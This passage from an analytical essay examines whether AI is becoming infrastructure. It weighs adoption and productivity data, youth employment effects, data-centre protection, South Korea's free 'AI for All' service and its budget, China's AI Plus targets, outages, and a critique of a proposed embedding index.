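Esposito and Zhang caution that the shares for electric motors and AI have different denominators. The motor figure is a share of the power factories used, so it measures how much work motors did. The AI figure is a share of workers, so someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as a full user. A closer match would be the share of work hours in which people use AI, which was about 4% in late 2024. Esposito and Zhang's comparison of the 24% of American firms using AI in October 2026 with the 25% of workers using computers in 1984 has a similar weakness, because it compares firms with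 workers.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that people have tried AI quickly, but much weaker evidence that AI has become part of how firms work, which was the slow part of adopting electricity.

### Productivity so far

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the past three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. They also expected it to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

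Such small effects are about what one would expect from the hours people report using AI. If everyone used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, as the executives did, and got 30% more done in that time, total output would rise by about 1.1%. Spread over three years, that gain would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in national productivity figures. The executives' forecast comes to less than half a percent a year, so they don't expect an economic transformation before 2030 either. They may be wrong, since few had much experience with agents when they answered.

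### Jobs, especially for young workers

Employment figures are also mostly unchanged, with one important exception. Esposito and Zhang describe a 2025 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations. The decline was concentrated where AI does tasks in place of people rather than helping them. In an August 2026 update, the three put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

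The 16% decline compares these young workers in exposed occupations with those in other occupations, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. Suppose there were 100 of them in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If the first group shrank to 92 while the second grew to 110, the first would be 16% smaller than the second, although it had lost only eight people. Firms could also make much of the adjustment by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

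The competing explanation is that something other than AI hurt the same occupations at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Remote work may also have contributed, because many of the exposed jobs can be done from home, and firms may be less willing to hire beginners when few experienced colleagues are in the office to train them.

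The timing at least partly supports this explanation. Employment in computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to language models, peaked in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Nearly a year later, only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. But neither interest rates nor remote work obviously explains why the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI replaces tasks. AI probably caused some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

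Broader data show no clear effect on earnings, hours or employment. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ruled out changes in earnings or hours of more than 2% two years after people adopted AI. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to early 2026. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models, existing workplaces had lost an extra 1.1% of 2019 employment. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from a small gain to a loss of nearly 5%.

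Job creation may also take longer than job losses to appear in official payroll figures. Studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that people started 10–20% more businesses in industries where AI can help with founding one. A founder may work alone for years before hiring anyone, and the payroll figures include the business only once it has employees.

Esposito and Zhang built a model of the economy to interpret the absence of a clear effect. In the model, a large improvement in AI that every firm could use at once would cut paid hours by 4.6%, which the employment figures rule out. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would fall by only 0.23% at the lowest point and then recover. Such a small fall would look the same as no effect in payroll figures, so those figures are compatible with AI changing the economy slowly or not at all.

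## Whether states and economies already treat AI as infrastructure

Governments use the word "infrastructure" for three different AI policies. Some protect data centres much as they protect power stations. Some buy computing capacity for universities and companies to share. South Korea also plans to give its whole population free AI services.

A country can protect its data centres without depending on AI, because they also hold medical records, bank accounts and most of what people keep online. Shared computers help a country develop AI, but most people never use them. Only Korea's plan treats AI itself as something everyone should have.

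### Protecting data centres

In September 2024 the British government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure, alongside energy, water and the emergency services. This was the first addition since 2015. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats, gave operators priority access to security agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and promised to coordinate the emergency services after an incident.

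The designation did not by itself legally require data centre companies to do anything, even keep running, and it gave them no automatic right to build. The government left new duties to a cyber security bill, which it introduced in November 2025. AI was a minor reason for the change, since ministers mostly talked about health records, financial data and the photos on people's phones. An AI company that rents space in a British data centre gets more help after a cyberattack, but it can still withdraw its chatbot at any time.

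In March 2026, drones struck data centres in the Gulf. Amazon's cloud business reported direct hits on two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a strike nearby. Cloud companies keep copies of data in several buildings so that customers can survive the loss of one, but this offers much less protection when two are lost at once. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. The strikes are good evidence that economies depend on data centres, but weaker evidence that they depend on AI, because a bank whose cloud provider goes down loses its ordinary software too.

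### Buying computers for public use

In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the British government aims to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, twentyfold by 2030. That would bring it to 420 "AI exaflops", or 4.2 × 10^20 simple operations a second. The government also estimates that Britain will need at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, and expects private companies to build most of it.

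The public machines would help researchers who can't afford to rent chips, but they would not let Britain compete with the largest developers. With all 420 exaflops running at full speed, the machines would take about seven and a half years to complete the biggest training run that Epoch AI projects for 2030.

South Korea is buying on a larger scale. According to the OECD, its science ministry is spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 advanced chips, which Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao operate. In SBS's *모두의 AI, KTX 예매 등 에이전트 서비스 추가*, the head of the agency that runs many of the country's AI programmes said the state had bought the equivalent of another 19,000 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026. He thought this had already eased the shortage somewhat.

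Chips remain scarce under public ownership, so someone still has to ration them. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to publish its allocation rules early and reserve some chips for small firms and university laboratories (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*).

The table breaks down the science ministry's AI budget for 2027, using the September proposal in 서 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. Parliament kept the total when it passed the budget on 2 December.

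| Purpose | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Leading AI models and technology | 5.59 |
| AI services and their use | 1.86 |
| Access, education and international projects | 1.17 |
| Data centres, robotics and AI chips | 0.80 |
| Total | 9.42 |

The Korean programme mostly pays for Korean companies to build better models. Its largest single purchase is 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips for 3.85 trillion won. The free AI service for the public, Korea's best-known AI policy, gets 0.25 trillion won, less than 3% of the total.

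### Korea's "AI for All"

In July 2026, the Korean government announced a free general-purpose AI service for the country's almost 52 million residents. It promises no usage limits and plans to run the service until the end of 2030. According to The Korea Times' *Can AI be a public utility?*, officials describe using AI as a basic skill, like arithmetic or reading the Korean alphabet, and warn that unequal access could widen other social divides.

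The ministry chose three groups of companies from six bidders on 28 August to build the service, as Choi (2026) reported in *SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT Selected for 'Everyone's AI' Project*. The telephone companies SK Telecom and KT lead groups of 20 and 17 members, and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, leads a group of 15. The state supplies 512 B200 chips for the groups to share in 2026, and from 2027 it will pay them to rent chips instead.

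OhmyNews' *전국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI'로 확정* describes how people will reach the three services. SK Telecom's service works through ordinary phone calls and text messages as well as an app, so it should suit people who find apps difficult. Kakao's appears as a character inside KakaoTalk, the messaging app. KT's service focuses on everyday matters such as housing and shopping, and KT also plans to offer it on television.

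The state requires at least half of the AI the companies use to be Korean, and at least 30% to come from Korean companies other than the operator. The Korea Times describes the 30% as "another" 30% on top of the half, which would leave at most 20% for foreign models. Naver, the country's largest internet company, has its own model but stayed out because of the requirement to use rivals' models and the short deadlines, according to *Південна Корея зробить штучний інтелект безкоштовним*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал.

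The quota makes the programme an industrial policy as well as a public service. The operator may have to use a Korean model even for tasks that a foreign one does better, in which case users get worse results to help the domestic industry.

### Whether the service has launched

South Korea's government-led "AI for Everyone" (모두의 AI) services had not launched as of 3 December 2026. The ministry has set the launch for 15 December, and the companies were still making their final checks on 2 December (The Korea Times, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026). On 1 December, only people connected with the services could use the test version (SBS, *'모두의 AI' 이달 15일 출시*).

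The launch will also be incomplete. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the government would connect 31 public services in 2026 and 15 more in 2027, and that the finished version might come at the end of 2027, according to OhmyNews' *'모두의 AI', 외산 유료 버전 90% 성능 무료로*. The first group includes tax advice and more than 100 kinds of electronic certificate. Although the government has promised an agent for every citizen, the agency in charge says it is concentrating on chatbots this year and in 2027 will add agents that can, for example, book train tickets.

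Bae says the service is 90% as good as foreign companies' paid versions. That figure is hard to judge without a published test, and whether people switch will depend on the service's quality. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* reports that ChatGPT already has an estimated 23.45 million monthly users in Korea. Kakao had hoped for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). But a launch on 15 December leaves it about two weeks to meet the first target.

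Even the president, Lee Jae Myung, asked at the cabinet meeting why people would leave a service they found more convenient. He also opposed simply making the new one free. He suggested giving people coupons so that the companies would have to compete for them, or a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. So two weeks before launch, the financing could still change.

### Whether the money is enough

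Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, worked out how many people 256 B200 chips could serve, which was the number the government then planned to give each operator. On Nvidia's figures, one chip running a medium-sized model writes about 10,000 tokens a second. Suppose each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, and demand at the busiest time is six times the average. The chips could then serve

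256 × 10,000 × 86,400 / (4 × 500 × 6) = 18.4 million people a day

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. By the same formula, 2,000 chips could serve 144 million people a day, nearly three times the population of South Korea.

The ministry expects to rent about 2,000 chips in 2027, which the official in charge told 서 would serve about 10 million daily users. (Money Today's *'AI for All'* (2026), a translated article, describes the 10 million as annual users, probably by mistake.) The ministry is therefore allowing about 14 times as much computing per person as Nam did. That is sensible, because Nam's example uses a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while some Korean models have more than 500 billion. Conversations also get longer as people grow used to AI, and agents need many more steps than chatbots.

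By the ministry's figures, though, the service can handle only about a fifth of the country's 52 million residents on any one day, so it can offer "unlimited" use to everyone only if most people don't use it that day.

The budget is 250 billion won a year, or about €155 million. 세계일보's *전화·카톡·검색으로 쓰는 국산 AI* divides the 2027 amount into 170 billion won for renting chips, 30 billion for running the three services, and 50 billion for shared and open agents. The annual budget comes to about €3 per resident, or €15 for each of the 10 million expected daily users, which is less than the price of one month of a typical $20 subscription.

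Agents could push the service over this budget. Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that Meta's Muse agent has a capital cost of $25–50 per user, partly because each agent gets its own virtual computer. For 10 million users, that would be $250–500 million, well above what Korea plans to spend on the whole service in a year. The comparison is rough because equipment lasts several years and Korean agents may be simpler. Costs may also fall quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

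The companies are also supposed to earn their own money. An industry source quoted in *무료 AI에서 돈 버는 AI로* (윤, 2026) warns that gaining free users is different from making a profit. If the companies can't persuade people to pay for specialised services, the state will have to keep paying or let the quality decline.

### What China's targets count

China is also promoting AI across its economy, but it sets targets for use and does not promise everyone a service. In August 2025 the State Council, the central government's highest executive body, published opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for the penetration rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent society"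 by 2035.

The document doesn't define the 90% rate, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that nearly all of the Chinese economy will run on AI by 2030. The rate could be a share of people, firms or devices, and it combines physical products with software. The document's examples of intelligent terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, home devices and wearables.

If devices count, China could reach the target without anyone coming to rely on AI. Suppose every phone sold from August 2025 qualifies and people replace their phones every four years, at an even rate. Then 70% of phones in use would qualify by mid-2028 and 90% by early 2029, including phones whose owners never open the AI features. Getting 90% of firms to use agents in their main work would be much harder. Since officials can choose the measure later, China could announce that it has met the 2030 target even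 if AI is still far from being infrastructure.

The targets still matter because they give provincial governments and state companies a reason to buy AI and report that they use it. That should speed up adoption, but it may also encourage purchases that look good in reports and have little effect.

### What stops when AI stops

Dependence on a service is easiest to see when it fails. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted banks, airlines, government websites and popular apps for much of the day. Cloud computing had already become infrastructure in the sense that many other services failed when it did. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, but most of them could wait or use something else when it was partly unavailable for more than ten hours on 10 June that year. People mostly reported interruptions to writing, study and coding.

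Italy had a longer interruption, when OpenAI blocked users there for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on GitHub in Italy with those in other European countries. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose, so some people probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT.

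Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and found a much smaller effect. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The revised results suggest that most programmers coped with the ban, whereas a sudden 50% fall would have been strong evidence of dependence.

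The ban and the outage happened before companies widely used agents, so dependence on AI has probably grown since. Many developers in METR's later trial were unwilling to work without AI, though this doesn't show that they couldn't. Companies that have built AI into their own software are more exposed than people who use a chatbot, because they may have nobody ready to do the work by hand.

The harm from losing AI also depends on how much work it does now. If people use it as lightly as executives said they did, losing it for a week would reduce output by perhaps 1%, while a week without electricity would stop most work.

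Korean officials are planning for a larger loss in the future. Jung Jai-hun, SK Telecom's chief executive, says daily life could come to a halt if a dispute cut off access to foreign AI, according to 세계일보. Lee also cites security, and wants Koreans' data to stay under Korean control (CNA, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*). A domestic service would be useful if a foreign company withdrew, but it would protect less well against a chip shortage, since the Korean services will also run on Nvidia chips.

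### A proposed measure of embedding

In April 2026 an electrical engineer in Turkey proposed a way to measure how far AI has become part of a country's infrastructure. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, starts with an Autonomy Index, the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

*AIx* = (*D* + *E* + *R* + *M*) / 4

*D* is the share of operating decisions that AI makes without a person overriding them, and *E* is how far the system carries out its own decisions. *R* is how well the system responds to incoming information, and *M* is how far it can change its own model or rules.

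The Infrastructure Coupling Coefficient multiplies three more scores:

*ICC* = *E*p × *D*p × *P*p

*E*p is AI's penetration of energy infrastructure, *D*p is its dependence on data infrastructure, and *P*p is how deeply it is embedded in physical systems. Because these scores are multiplied together, the coefficient is zero if any of them is zero. Nogay then calculates the Technological Transition Potential as *TTP* = *AIx* × *ICC*. AI becomes the next general-purpose technology when *TTP* exceeds a threshold, *τ*.

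| Field | Autonomy Index | Coupling coefficient | Transition potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Smart electricity grids | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Finance | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Research laboratories | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Nogay presents these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. Some look far too high. For manufacturing to have a coefficient of 0.80, its three scores would have to average about 0.93, yet only about a quarter of American firms say they use AI for anything. Nogay also gives no value for the threshold. The table lists manufacturing as past it and electricity grids as near it, so the threshold presumably lies between 0.49 and 0.64, but Nogay doesn't explain why it should.

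The formulas cause other problems. Autonomy is an average, so a system could score 0.75 even if a person overrides its every decision, as long as its other three scores are perfect. The coupling coefficient is a product, so one low factor keeps the result low. A payments network could therefore score low because it has little physical equipment, even if its failure would stop a whole economy.

The most serious problem with Nogay's test is that electricity fails it. Nogay gives electricity an autonomy score of about zero because it makes no decisions, so its transition potential is also about zero. The test therefore can't be a general test of infrastructure. It measures whether AI runs operations on its own within important systems, which combines two separate claims in the forecast for 2030.

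Nogay also models how the scores grow. The Autonomy Index and the coupling coefficient each follow a logistic curve up to a ceiling set by law, safety and physical limits. The transition potential therefore cannot exceed the product of the two ceilings. If regulators held autonomy at 0.7 and coupling could not pass 0.8, the potential could not pass 0.56, and whether that was enough would depend on the missing threshold. This usefully shows how a country could have excellent AI and never reach the transition. But later in the paper, Nogay makes coupling grow with total computing, without a ceiling, and does not reconcile the two equations.

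None of the formulas includes what happens when the AI fails. Two call centres where AI answers 80% of calls would get the same scores even if one had enough trained staff to handle 70% of its normal calls by hand and the other could handle only 20%. Only the second would be in serious trouble during an outage. A better measure would record how much output an organisation loses without AI and how long it takes to recover. Companies could collect that information by switching off their AI for a day, much as they test backup generators.

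### Utility, product or cheap commodity

People who want governments to provide AI argue that it is becoming too important for access to depend on ability to pay. Someone who can't spend $20 or $30 a month gets a weaker model or a limited number of questions, and the company can tighten those limits whenever it likes. The Korean government makes this argument about free versions of foreign services. Frischmann's account of infrastructure gives another reason to subsidise use, since people other than the user also gain. If AI helps someone claim the right benefits or understand a doctor's letter, society gains more than that person would have paid.

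The case for public provision is strongest where AI connects to government services. A foreign chatbot can explain a tax form, but it needs the government's permission to file one. 세계일보 reports that the government and the companies don't expect to beat foreign models soon, and are relying on these connections and on knowledge of Korean life. An executive at LG Uplus, a telephone company, wants ministries to share one AI channel instead of each building its own service. Sharing should save money, but a single fault could then affect many services at once.

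If an agent in a public AI service miscalculates someone's benefits, that person may take the answer as an official decision. Nik Kairinos, whose company tests AI services for risks, asks whether the government or the company providing the service would be responsible for the mistake. The head of the agency in charge of the Korean programme admits that early planning gave little weight to such problems, and in late November the agency was still discussing safeguards with the companies.

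Governments usually regulate utilities because customers can't go elsewhere, as nobody will lay a second set of water pipes to their house. That reason hardly applies to chatbots, since a user can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini in a minute and Korea is paying for three competing services. TechRadar's writer doubts that governments should offer general-purpose chatbots, because models improve so fast that taxpayers would be funding an endless race against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ko objects that public chatbots could take customers from Korean start-ups. He wants public bodies to buy Korean AI services, which would give small companies a record they can show to other customers. Lee's coupons would be a compromise, because the state would pay for access while users chose the supplier.

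The newest agents look even less like a utility, because the companies restrict access by price or country. OpenAI limits its Dots agent to people who pay at least $100 a month, SpaceX's Grok Bot requires a $30 subscription, and Anthropic's Claude Duet requires a $20 one. Meta offers Muse free, but initially only in the United States. These limits may last. After Americans voted in November for moratoriums on new data centres, executives at Meta and OpenAI said they expected data centres to become harder to build.

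The price of a fixed level of AI performance fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to about 7 cents in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop, according to a Stanford figure cited in Eurasia Review's *Moore’s Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer*. If that continues, AI as capable as 2026's will cost almost nothing by 2030, and a government that subsidises it will be paying for something people could easily afford.

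But a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low overall cost. The same article argues that buyers should count the full cost of solving a problem for good, including repeat calls, corrections and complaints. Heavier use can also raise the total bill, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. People also tend to move to the newest model, so the price of last year's model matters less to them.

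AI could also be both a commodity and part of an infrastructure, as electricity is. Power companies in many countries compete to sell the same electricity over wires that the state regulates. For AI, everyday answers will probably become cheap and interchangeable, and difficult work by agents will probably remain a product companies sell at a profit. The nearest equivalents to the wires are the data centres and the secure connections to government, banks and hospitals. States have already started to protect the data centres, and Korea is starting to build some of the connections. Regulating those would do more to prevent a damaging monopoly than running a national chatbot would, because a company that controlled the only connection to the tax office would be much harder to replace than one that had the best model.
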